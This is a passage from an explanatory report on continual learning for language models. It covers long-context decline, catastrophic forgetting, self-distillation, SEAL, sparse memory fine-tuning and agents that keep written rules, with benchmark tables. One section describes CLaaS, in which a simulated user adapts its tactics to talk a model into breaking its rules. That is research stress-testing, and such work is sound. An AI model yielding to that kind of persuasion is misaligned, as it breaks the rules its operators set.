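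### How well models use a long context

Fitting two years into memory is useful only if the model can find and combine what it needs. Patel told Amodei that people report worse performance in very long contexts. Amodei thought this happens because models are trained on shorter contexts, and he saw nothing that prevents training on longer ones.

*ATLAS* (2026) confirmed the decline in tests of 26 models on contexts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Most lost a roughly constant number of points with each doubling up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, some models' scores collapsed, while others lost only 5 to 15 more points by a million. A million is three doublings from 128,000, and 15 million is about four more. If the better models kept losing points at the same rate per doubling, they would lose another 7 to 20 by 15 million, which would be tolerable for some jobs. But this extrapolation is risky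 because other models' scores collapsed suddenly.

The decline is steeper when the answer depends on the whole context. In *CorpusQA* (2026), which requires analysis across large collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens or more, but their performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder. Most of what someone learns from two years of work is of the harder kind. For example, a bookkeeper's sense of which suppliers tend to overcharge comes from hundreds of invoices rather than one sentence she could look up.

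How well a model uses evidence also depends on where the evidence appears in the context. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a specialised decision model with up to 16,000 tokens of context, and all three made least use of evidence near the middle. This is a problem for a system meant to learn from a whole career, because nearly all of a long record lies between its beginning and its end.

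Longer contexts can also make models invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points at the longer length. When asked about things the documents never mentioned, GLM 4.5 Air made up an answer 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000. One model showed no decline, which supports Amodei's view that the weakness isn't inherent in long contexts.

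In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed more than 70% of tasks when the description of their environment took up 8,000 tokens, and far fewer as it grew. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that models running a simulated vending machine business sometimes go off course and lose large sums well before their context is full. An agent's context also includes its own mistakes. Models can keep returning to earlier errors in a long conversation, so users start a new one. An assistant meant to learn from two years of experience can't start over without losing what it has learned. Epoch AI suggests reinforcement learning on long tasks as a remedy because it rewards a model for staying consistent.

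Most of these results come from models that are no longer the best, but newer models aren't always better at this. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long documents. The tests may also require more accurate recall than a job does. Someone who read a handbook a year ago can forget its wording and still work better for having read it, and a model could likewise benefit from old records that it can't quote accurately. None of these studies measured that benefit or put 15 million tokens into a single context.

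### Whether a model can learn how to keep learning

Byrnes thinks that even a perfect long context would not be enough to replace continual learning. His essay is mainly about imitation learning, which means training a model to copy behaviour, as pretraining does with human text. His example is a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games from scratch by repeatedly adjusting its weights. Suppose a developer trains a network like those used in language models to predict this program's moves over a million steps, as it goes from hopeless to expert at Breakout. The developer then freezes the imitator's weights and lets it play.

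To keep up the imitation, the imitator would have to improve as the original did. The original improved because an algorithm repeatedly changed its weights, with each change building on the last. The imitator's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the combined effect of these changes in the calculations it does between moves. Byrnes considers this practically impossible. He says the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will do over millions of steps is to run it, and a system that runs it is no longer learning by imitation.

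Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A model can imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an introductory subject. It can't imitate the years in which a person develops a field that isn't in the training data. Byrnes accepts that a context can substitute for a small number of weight changes, but argues that no set of notes given to a 15-year-old would replace the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert.

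In the discussion, he proposes a test in which everything about linear algebra is removed from a model's training data, and the trained model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. The concepts depend on one another. For example, one must understand matrix multiplication before one can understand eigenvectors. A network processes each token through a fixed number of layers (40 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), so it can take only a limited number of steps towards understanding a page before it has to produce the next word. It then starts on the page again with the same weights, whereas a student's brain has changed by the time they return to the page the next day.

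One commenter replied that a model can write down what it has worked out. It might explain a matrix in terms it already understands, and when it reads this explanation later, the stored keys and values have much the same effect as changed weights. A model with 40 layers can perform up to 40,000 sequential steps while writing 1,000 tokens. But the result of a step can return to the first layers only as a written token, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more pages of a textbook that the model doesn't understand. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at writing explanations they can use, but thought reinforcement learning could teach them to do it.

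That possibility limits what the imitation argument can show, because leading models no longer learn only by imitation. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards any habit that leads to success, including learning during the task. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games with its weights frozen, so models can acquire some new understanding in context. But those games require a few new ideas at most, while linear algebra has many layers of new ideas. Nobody had run Byrnes's test when he proposed it in March 2026. Many jobs may not require learning anything that deep. A new bookkeeper has to learn the firm's suppliers and habits, but she can describe nearly all of them with concepts she already has.

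### What compression into weights might add

Weights have far less room per token than a context does, as the figures for Llama 3 70B showed. A network therefore can't store most of its training text and has to find rules that account for many passages at once. For example, the rule for multiplying takes less space than a list of a thousand multiplications, and it also works for those not on the list.

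A model can also write a rule in its notes. If the assistant records that everything the bakery leases goes under rent, it has condensed several corrections into one line without any training. Changing the weights helps most where notes work badly. An editor may be unable to explain what makes a clip funny, but training a model on thousands of her choices might still capture it. A note also has no effect unless the system finds it and recognises that it applies, while a changed weight can affect everything the model does. If Byrnes is right, only changes to the weights let a model keep building new concepts on other new concepts for years.

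a16z's *Why we need continual learning* makes a similar case for genuine discovery, for security and for knowledge too tacit to express in language. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in new directions of research. Its point about tacit knowledge is the most convincing, because a model can't read what nobody has written. Security is plausible too, since an attacker who finds a weakness in a frozen model can use it again until the developer releases a fix. For discovery, the argument depends on whether Byrnes is right about new concepts.

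Compression loses detail. The bookkeeper wants the exact amount of last March's flour invoice, which a database stores perfectly and a network might get slightly wrong. She also wants an assistant whose judgement has improved over two years. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. By that account, models already have superhuman memory in both their weights and their context, and lack only a way to move what they learn from one to the other.

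## Learning after release by changing the weights

The most direct way to move what a model has learned from its context into its weights is to keep training it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first saw in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports that it is just as hard to avoid in modern language models. Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget more or less than smaller ones.

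### How new training erases an old skill

Suppose a tiny network predicts the prices in a bakery. It has one weight, s, that affects every product, and one more weight for each product:

loaf = s + a

cake = s + b

A loaf costs £2 and a cake costs £3. The network has learned about loaves, with s = 1 and a = 1. It hasn't trained on cakes yet, so b = 0 and its price for a cake is £1, which is £2 too low. The developer then trains it on cakes alone. Because s and b contribute equally to the answer, training raises each of them by 1. Its price for a cake is now right, at 2 + 1 = £3. But its price for a loaf has also risen to 2 + 1 = £3, although none of the new data concerned loaves.

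The network could have got both prices right if training had left s at 1 and raised b to 2. The data on cakes couldn't favour that solution over the one training found, because both price cakes perfectly.

Forgetting is harder to avoid when weights are scarce. If s were the network's only weight, it couldn't be 2 and 3 at once. The developer could start from the old value of 2 and penalise any movement away from it, by minimising

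(s − 3)² + λ · (s − 2)²

λ is the strength of the penalty, and the best value is s = (3 + 2λ)/(1 + λ). With no penalty, the network learns the price of cakes and forgets the price of loaves. With λ = 1, s is £2.50 and the network gets both prices wrong. With a very large λ, it remembers the price of loaves and learns nothing new. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, treats forgetting in general as a result of limited capacity, since a network has to lose some old information to store new information. The two-weight bakery example shows that a network can also forget when it has plenty of spare capacity.

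### Older remedies

IBM groups the traditional remedies into three families, all of which would work in the bakery. Replay mixes old examples with new ones. If the network is trained on loaves and cakes together, it reaches s ≈ 1.67, a ≈ 0.33 and b ≈ 1.33, which give both prices correctly. Developers still mix old data with new when they update a model. But *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model has more and more to replay as it gains experience. Modern models also go through many stages of training, and the developer has to preserve the results of each one.

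A second approach penalises changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, estimates how much each weight mattered and makes the more important ones harder to change. In the bakery example, s mattered to loaves and b did not, so training would raise b and leave s alone. Learning a new task while preserving earlier ones gets harder as more tasks depend on the same weights.

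The third approach freezes the old weights and adds new ones. Its most popular form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Google offers its business customers for Gemini. Transformer compares the added weights, called an adapter, to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for changing a recipe but a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Research that Lin and colleagues cite also found that models trained with LoRA forget less than models trained the ordinary way, but learn less too.

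### Training on the model's own attempts

Recent work suggests that forgetting depends heavily on whose answers a model trains on. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers someone else wrote. They trained dozens of copies of a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They tested each copy on unrelated skills. The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept their old skills almost intact as they improved, while the copies that imitated answers forgot a lot, especially when trained on mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss in other skills.

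A simpler experiment helped explain why. A small network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could do so by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose that, when shown a 4, the network at first answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.2 and an odd digit with probability 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer, so it removes most of the odd answers and can leave the balance between 4 and 8 as it was. If the network instead imitates a teacher who labels every even digit "8", it also has to stop answering "4". Both networks may reach 99% accuracy, but the second has changed much more. One can measure the change with the KL divergence:

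KL = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y before training and q(y) is its probability afterwards. The divergence is 0.43 if the first network ends with probabilities of about 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, and 3.15 if the second ends with 0.005, 0.985 and 0.01.

The researchers measured forgetting on pictures of clothes that the network had already learned to recognise. Forgetting rose with the KL divergence along the same curve, whichever training method they used. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in this experiment and 71% in the language models. They also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least possible change, and a network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning gives no special protection against forgetting. It stays close to the original model because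 it is on-policy, meaning it trains the model on the model's own attempts.

But reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a bookkeeper who corrects a report doesn't provide a score. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found a way to train on-policy from demonstrations alone. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, but their method uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question.

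Suppose the student has reached the line for the vans in the bakery's accounts. It gives the word "equipment" a probability of 0.8 and "rent" 0.1. The teacher, which has the bookkeeper's corrected report in its context, gives "equipment" 0.05 and "rent" 0.9. The training software moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and does the same for every other word the student writes. The student therefore gets feedback on each word, whereas plain reinforcement learning gives it one score at the end. With enough practice, the student should write "rent" without seeing the correction.

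The method relies on the teacher learning well from its context. In a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The researchers also taught it about natural disasters from after its original training, using Wikipedia articles totalling about 200,000 tokens. The indirect questions in the table were about consequences of the facts, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

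| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Imitating written answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen model shown the right article | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly beat the other ways of changing the weights, but looking up the right article was still slightly better. So there is little reason to retrain a system on plain facts if it can reliably find the right article.

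Skills are a better reason to change the weights. When the researchers taught one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, self-distillation let it learn each skill while keeping the earlier ones. With imitation, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. The advantage of self-distillation grew with model size. On the science questions, it scored lower than imitation in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher with 7 billion and 7 points higher with 14 billion. It used about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and took four times as long. Some forgetting remained, and the student sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text", copied from a teacher that had been given a text.

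These experiments used expert demonstrations, which most users won't write. In the second of his June 2026 essays for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes a version where the teacher's context is everything that built up during a long working session. He thinks this is much better than training a model to predict the session's transcript, because people don't improve at a job by memorising every word of each day.

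A single round of this can only make permanent what the model could learn in context, so it doesn't answer Byrnes's objection that some subjects require many layers of new concepts. Repeated rounds might, because the model's weights would change before it read the next textbook, as a student's brain does.

### Models that write their own training notes

Software can also change a model's weights for a single problem, a method called test-time training. It builds a small training set from the problem itself, trains the model on it briefly and then runs the model to get an answer. For an ARC puzzle, it rotates, flips and resizes the example grids to get more examples of the same rule. It normally discards the weight changes afterwards.

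*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the model decides how to carry out such training. In an inner loop, the model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which may contain training notes or settings. The software then uses the self-edit to train a copy of the model. In an outer loop, the software tests the copy and uses reinforcement learning to make the model write more self-edits like the successful ones.

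The system is best known for scoring 72.5% on ARC puzzles. The researchers used a model with 1 billion weights that could solve very few ARC puzzles, so they selected 11 for training and 8 for testing that they already knew it could solve after test-time training with the right settings. The model wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, and 29 of the 40 led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of the 40 without the reinforcement learning. Settings chosen by people solved every puzzle, as the selection guaranteed. The 72.5% is therefore the share of attempts in which the model chose good settings, on puzzles for which good settings were known to exist. A column in Mint misread the result in October 2026, reporting that the model had solved over 70% of the puzzles in the test set.

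SEAL's other experiment is closer to learning on the job. A model with 7 billion weights read a passage, wrote notes on its implications, trained on them and then answered questions without seeing the passage. It got 32.7% right before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on its own notes raised the score to 39.7%, and training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's own notes raised it to 47.0%. Restating a passage in several ways evidently helps a network absorb it.

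However, the choice of instructions mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in different ways, it scored 49.4%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 55.6%. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL's self-edits can only supply data and settings for a fixed training procedure, although a self-edit could in principle be any program that improves the system.

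SEAL also doesn't prevent forgetting. When the model learned eight passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the software has to train and test a separate copy of the model. One round of reinforcement learning on 50 passages took 750 of these evaluations and about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. Someone also has to supply questions and answers for each passage, which rules out learning from ordinary documents unless the model can write its own tests.

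### Changing only the weights that matter

In the two-weight bakery, the ideal solution was to change b and leave s alone. Lin and colleagues tried the same thing in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 adjustable numbers. The model uses only a few of these slots for each token, so the researchers could see which ones it used for a new fact.

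Some slots are useful for almost any text, for example because they help with grammar. To avoid overwriting them, the researchers compared the slots used for the new fact with those used in 1,000 batches of ordinary text:

score = (share of lookups for the new fact) × ln(1,001/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of ordinary batches that used the slot. A slot that gets 0.05% of the lookups and was used in three ordinary batches scores about 0.0028. A slot that gets ten times as many lookups but was used in every ordinary batch scores zero, because ln(1) = 0. The software then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores, which make up 0.05% of the memory.

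The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using several paraphrases of each, then measured how far its score fell on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Training all the weights cut that score by 89% and LoRA cut it by 71%, but sparse memory fine-tuning cut it by only 11% while learning the new facts equally well. Part of the advantage came from a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, but the sparse method still forgot less with the same optimiser. It also did better when the model learned from 1,824 pieces of Wikipedia articles in sequence.

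This model had a memory layer from the start, but existing commercial models may not have one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to models that had already finished pretraining, and again found rapid learning with little forgetting. With full fine-tuning, the models learned less and became much worse at maths problems. But both studies mainly taught facts, which a frozen model can look up. Lin and colleagues want models to get better at coding and reasoning with experience, but they haven't yet shown that a few hundred memory slots can store a skill as well as they store a fact.

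### Learning from use

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, Microsoft, March 2026) combines written notes with self-distillation. The method first records what a model does in its users' environment and what happens next. The model reads these records in order and adds general lessons to a list of notes. The developer then trains the model to behave without the notes as it would with them in its context, sends the updated model back to the users, and the cycle starts again. The method requires no grades, and the developer never needs access to the users' systems.

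The researchers tested it on two small grid games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, a player crosses a three-by-three grid while avoiding two holes. A model with 1.7 billion weights succeeded 7.3% of the time at first, 23.8% with its notes in context and 31.1% after training moved the notes into its weights. More rounds improved the results further. The model kept nearly all its ability to follow general instructions, but that ability declined when the researchers trained it on the teacher's answers instead of its own.

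In the other game, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, a model with 4 billion weights started at 7.5%. It scored 18.2% with notes in its context and 21.4% after training on them. With raw records of play, it scored 10.9% in context but only 7.8% after training. This supports Patel's view that a learner has to extract lessons from its day instead of memorising it.

But Frozen Lake is an easy test of transfer. If the start and goal stay in opposite corners, as is standard, there are only 21 ways to place two holes in the other seven squares. Many of the 128 test maps must then have been identical, and the model had probably seen nearly all of them in training. Each round also used 1,280 or 6,400 samples of play, whereas a bookkeeper won't correct the same assistant thousands of times.

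CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", needs much less experience. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, 100 conversations in a row. In each one, it had to follow complicated rules while another model, acting as the user, tried to talk it into breaking them. The simulated user changed its tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B got only one attempt at each conversation, as it would in real work, so CLaaS couldn't use methods that compare many attempts at the same task.

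CLaaS stores recent conversations and repeatedly trains an adapter on them while the model keeps running. This is a form of replay, used mainly to get more out of scarce data. The best version kept each conversation available for up to 50 updates and used a kind of self-distillation in which the teacher receives feedback from the environment, such as an error message, instead of a correct answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind from the one described above.

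| Method | Success on later, unseen conversations | Final success on all conversations | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% | – |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The final score of 75.2% includes conversations the model had already trained on. The score of 61.2% on conversations it hadn't yet seen is better evidence that it had learned something general, and is still more than twice the score with examples in context.

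This comparison is weak evidence against Amodei's view that learning in context may be enough. Examples in context didn't help the 8-billion-weight model at all, which suggests that it was poor at using them. A frontier model might do far better with the same examples. The conversations also all tested one kind of skill, and a program judged whether the model had kept to the rules. Fallah and colleagues call the system a prototype and hope to replace the program's judgements with signals from the environment.

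### Parts that learn at different speeds

People seem to store what they learn in more than one part of the brain. The hippocampus records new experiences quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. Google has tried to build a similar division into its Titans design, which Transformer describes. A small memory module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen.

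*Nested Learning* extends this to a range of speeds. It treats a network as learning processes nested inside one another, each with its own update schedule. One block might change after every few words, another after every few thousand, and a third hardly ever. In the bakery, a fast block could learn today's special offer while a slow one held the normal price, so the offer wouldn't erase the normal price. Google's prototype of this idea, Hope, combines a self-modifying version of Titans with memory blocks that change at different rates.

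According to IBM, Google reported that Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, and was more accurate on common-sense questions. Hope was also better than some rival designs at finding a single fact in a long text. These tests measure reading and recall more than improvement at a job over months. Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI architecture at IBM, said the work doesn't solve forgetting, though he thought that spreading updates over time could reduce it.

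### Dreaming

All of these methods depend on how much experience a model gets, and one customer provides little. In his essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggests that a model could multiply that experience by "dreaming". It would build simulated tasks from what it had seen of the customer's work, practise them many times and update its weights with whatever worked. He imagines a user starting this with a command, much as users of coding agents now ask for a summary of a long session, but this command would use a huge amount of computing power and change the model itself. If dreaming worked, Patel thinks it would be a fourth way to turn computing power into ability, after pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

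Patel's precedent is EfficientZero, the predecessor of the game-playing program described earlier. EfficientZero rehearses dozens of imagined games for every step it takes in the real one. Dreaming would also address the shortage of tasks that a developer can repeat, because the model would build its own. But the model would also learn from any mistakes in the simulation. If the simulated suppliers always accept late payment, an assistant may learn to pay late and annoy real suppliers. Patel calls the idea much more speculative than self-distillation, because a workplace is far harder to simulate than an Atari game.

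CLaaS does something similar on a small scale, with one model playing the user while another learns. But its researchers supplied the scenarios and a program to judge the results, whereas a dreaming model would have to generate both from a few days of work.

### From experiments to products

The experiments have so far been small:

| Method | Weights in the model | Longest sequence of learning |
|---|---|---|
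| SEAL | 7 billion | 8 passages |
| Self-distillation from demonstrations | 7 billion (14 billion for a single skill) | 3 skills |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts or 1,824 pieces of text |
| Online Experiential Learning | 1.7 to 8 billion | 2 or 3 rounds of up to 100 updates |
| CLaaS | 8 billion | 100 conversations |

If a frontier model has 5 trillion weights, as Patel estimates, it is over 350 times as large as the largest of these models. Size may help, since self-distillation worked better in larger models. The short length of the experiments is a more serious limitation. An assistant that updated its weights every working day for two years would make about 500 updates, covering many different skills. Only one test had more separate lessons than that, and it taught only facts.

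Storing separate weights for each customer would be affordable with adapters. LoRA leaves a large grid of weights W frozen and adds the product of two thin grids, so that the model uses W + B·A. If W has d rows and d columns, it contains d² numbers, while B and A together contain 2·r·d, where r is a small number that the developer chooses. For d = 8,192 and r = 16, the adapter is

2 · 16/8,192 ≈ 0.4%

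of the size of the original. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so an adapter in this proportion would need about half a gigabyte. For 10,000 customers, full copies would take up 1.4 million gigabytes and adapters about 5,500. Customers with adapters can also share the chips that hold the frozen model, whereas each full copy would need chips of its own whenever its owner wanted an answer.

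Training costs more than storage. The CLaaS prototype used one H100 chip to run the model and another to train it, so learning doubled the hardware needed, although a commercial service could train less often. The developer would also have to check whether each customer's version had lost skills or drifted in harmful ways. Patel pointed out, in discussing Cursor Tab, that one customer's data may be too little to learn from. As of June 2026, he had not seen a product that changed its weights differently for different users.

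No frontier developer appears to have released a general model whose weights change as people use it. The columnist in Mint wrote in October 2026 that the laboratories have yet to ship such models, and guessed that safety concerns are holding them back. The columnist is a lawyer who misreported SEAL's score, so the column is weak evidence, and the laboratories may have systems they haven't announced. Goodhart gave IBM a commercial reason for caution, saying that customers trust a model with fixed weights because what worked yesterday should still work today.

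## Learning after release by keeping records while the weights stay fixed

Customers who want fixed weights can still have a system that improves if its harness keeps written records and feeds them back to the model. These records may be facts about a user, rules for particular situations, or skill files, which are procedures an agent loads when a task requires them.

### From a mistake to a rule

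Suppose the bakery assistant has listed the leased vans as equipment and the bookkeeper has moved them to rent. After the conversation, the harness shows the model what it did along with her correction, and asks it to write a lesson. The model writes:

WHEN the bakery leases an item, THEN list the payments under rent.

The harness stores this rule with a query that a later assistant might use to find it, such as where to put payments for leased equipment. A month later, the bakery leases a coffee machine. The assistant starts with an empty context, searches the store, finds the rule and uses the right column. If the bookkeeper corrects the assistant again, the model revises the rule.

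Each step can go wrong, starting with the lesson. Her correction gave the right column but not the reason, so the model might have written that everything with a monthly payment belongs under rent. That rule works for the vans but not for an oven bought on a loan. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that lessons written freely after a task often helped with similar tasks but did harm in cases that only looked similar. Broad, vague lessons did the most harm. The paper's remedy is to test each new lesson on look-alike cases and previously solved tasks before keeping it.

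A good lesson can also get worse after it is saved, because many systems have the model periodically condense its notes. According to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), condensing tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In one experiment, an agent worked through 15 tasks in a simulated science laboratory. When it merged its lessons from all the tasks into one store, it collected overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast as when it wrote separate notes for each task, and it performed worse.

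Then the agent has to find the right note. As a store grows, newer notes may rank above an old one in every search, so the agent never sees it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this "functional forgetting". Finding the wrong note can be worse than finding none. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a detailed procedure for a task that resembled its own but had the opposite goal. The agent followed it exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task.

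Revision fails when the agent corrects a fact that will soon change again. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed Claude Opus 5 through a game in which one control reverses direction between some levels. In all three runs, the agent carried the direction from level 4 into level 5, where it was wrong. In one run, the agent then corrected the direction and carried the correction into level 6, which was wrong there too. In the other two, it turned the direction into a setting that it had to choose each time, and at level 6 it found the right choice within a few actions. The equivalent for the bakery would be a rule to check whether each van is leased, instead of a note that the vans are leased.

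### A bank agent that keeps notes

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested the whole cycle on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. In each task, the agent talks with a customer played by another model and makes changes in the bank's database. It succeeds only if the database ends up exactly right. The agent isn't given the bank's rules and has to search about 700 policy documents for them. Leading models succeed about 25% of the time, and only about 40% when given the essential documents directly.

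The researchers compared three versions of the agent:

- **No memory:** the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one conversation to the next.
- **Verdict only:** after each conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded. If it had failed, it could record what to avoid but not guess at the right answer.
- **Correction:** after a failure, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions and had to write a WHEN–THEN rule from it. Software rejected any rule that left out an essential detail.

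The agents with memory started with an empty store. They made four attempts at each task, or 388 conversations in total, and tried every task once before repeating any. They could write notes only after a conversation had ended, and saw old notes only if they searched for them.

| Model | Source of notes | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
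| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Sonnet's finished store | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's finished store | 31.4% | 46 |

With corrections, Mistral Large succeeded in 66 conversations, compared with 25 without memory. It solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, 18 on the second, 16 on the third and 23 on the fourth. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone. First attempts were about equally successful with and without memory, so the later improvement must have come from the notes.

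Notes written by one model also helped the other. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, mainly because Sonnet had solved many more tasks and so had more to pass on. Sonnet also gained from Mistral Large's notes, even though it was the stronger model. A company that changes models can keep its written notes, but it generally can't move an adapter trained for the old model to the new one.

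The obvious objection is that the agent had merely stored the answers to tasks it was about to see again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customers behaved differently each time, so the agent still had to recognise when a rule applied. That is fair, but it doesn't show that a lesson from one task helps with a different task, and their own results suggest that it didn't here. When the agents first attempted the later tasks, the store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Yet Mistral Large solved only 9 tasks on its first attempts with corrections, against 6 without memory, and Sonnet solved 26 against 22. Both differences could be chance. The researchers attribute the small gains to each task depending on its own rule.

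The results also show that a correct note is often not enough to solve a task. By the fourth attempt, Mistral Large should have had a verified rule for nearly every task, but it still failed 74 of the 97. It may have missed the note, not recognised that it applied, or been unable to carry out the steps.

All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, though they have released their data. They ran each version only once. The feedback was always correct, whereas a real bank's feedback would often be late, missing or wrong.

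### How a rule for one task harms others

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much a correct lesson can harm an agent's performance on other tasks in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*. Their agent repaired small programs with nine kinds of fault, such as mishandled boundaries or wrong ordering. After each batch of repairs, the model proposed an instruction of up to 360 characters. The harness kept the instruction only if it improved results on new programs with the same kind of fault and did not worsen results on kinds the agent had already met.

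In the first experiment, the agent always began with boundary faults. It learned rules such as counting the values where low ≤ x ≤ high, which passed the test in all eight runs. The harness then gave the rule to the agent for every task:

| Kind of fault | Change in score (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Boundary | +0.398 |
| Missing values | −0.461 |
| Rotation | −0.234 |
| Tie-breaking | −0.148 |
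| Splitting into chunks | −0.117 |

The four losses add up to 0.960, more than twice the gain. They did not show up in the test because the agent had not yet met any other kind of fault. Averaged over all kinds of fault and the whole run, the agent scored 0.713 with the rule and 0.775 with no learning. When Cheng and colleagues recalculated the results with the rule applied only to boundary faults, the score rose to 0.816.

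They then ran 27 more sequences, varying the order of the kinds of fault. Agents that kept a separate instruction for each kind of fault averaged 0.848, compared with 0.785 for one shared instruction and 0.793 for no learning. They accepted 63 instructions, and none lowered the next test score.

This relied on giving the harness each program's fault type, which may not be available in a real workplace. When software had to identify the fault type, the average score fell from 0.848 to 0.810. The researchers also deliberately gave the agent the wrong instruction at the end of the sequences. It scored 0.686, compared with 0.764 with the original instruction and 0.862 with the right one. A system that isn't sure which note applies may therefore do better to use none.

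The strict test also had a drawback. A more lenient test accepted 287 instructions, and although 11 of them lowered the next score, the average rose to 0.884. Under the strict test, the agent added instructions but never replaced one it had already accepted, even though the same kinds of fault came up repeatedly.

### An exam at work

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on work that is more like a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same role. In one, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent has to list the bug fixes in the newer version, measure the effects of one bug, adapt the fixes to the old design, get the result through a security review, and write to customers about chips already sold. The agent passes an assignment and moves on to the next only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages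 27 items.

The researchers tested 17 combinations of 11 models and four harnesses. The weights stayed fixed, but the harnesses could carry notes from one assignment or task to the next. In one run, the agents could submit each assignment only once. In the other, an agent that failed was told which category of requirements it had missed and could try once more.

| Harness and model | Assignments passed, one submission | With feedback and a second try |
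|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% |

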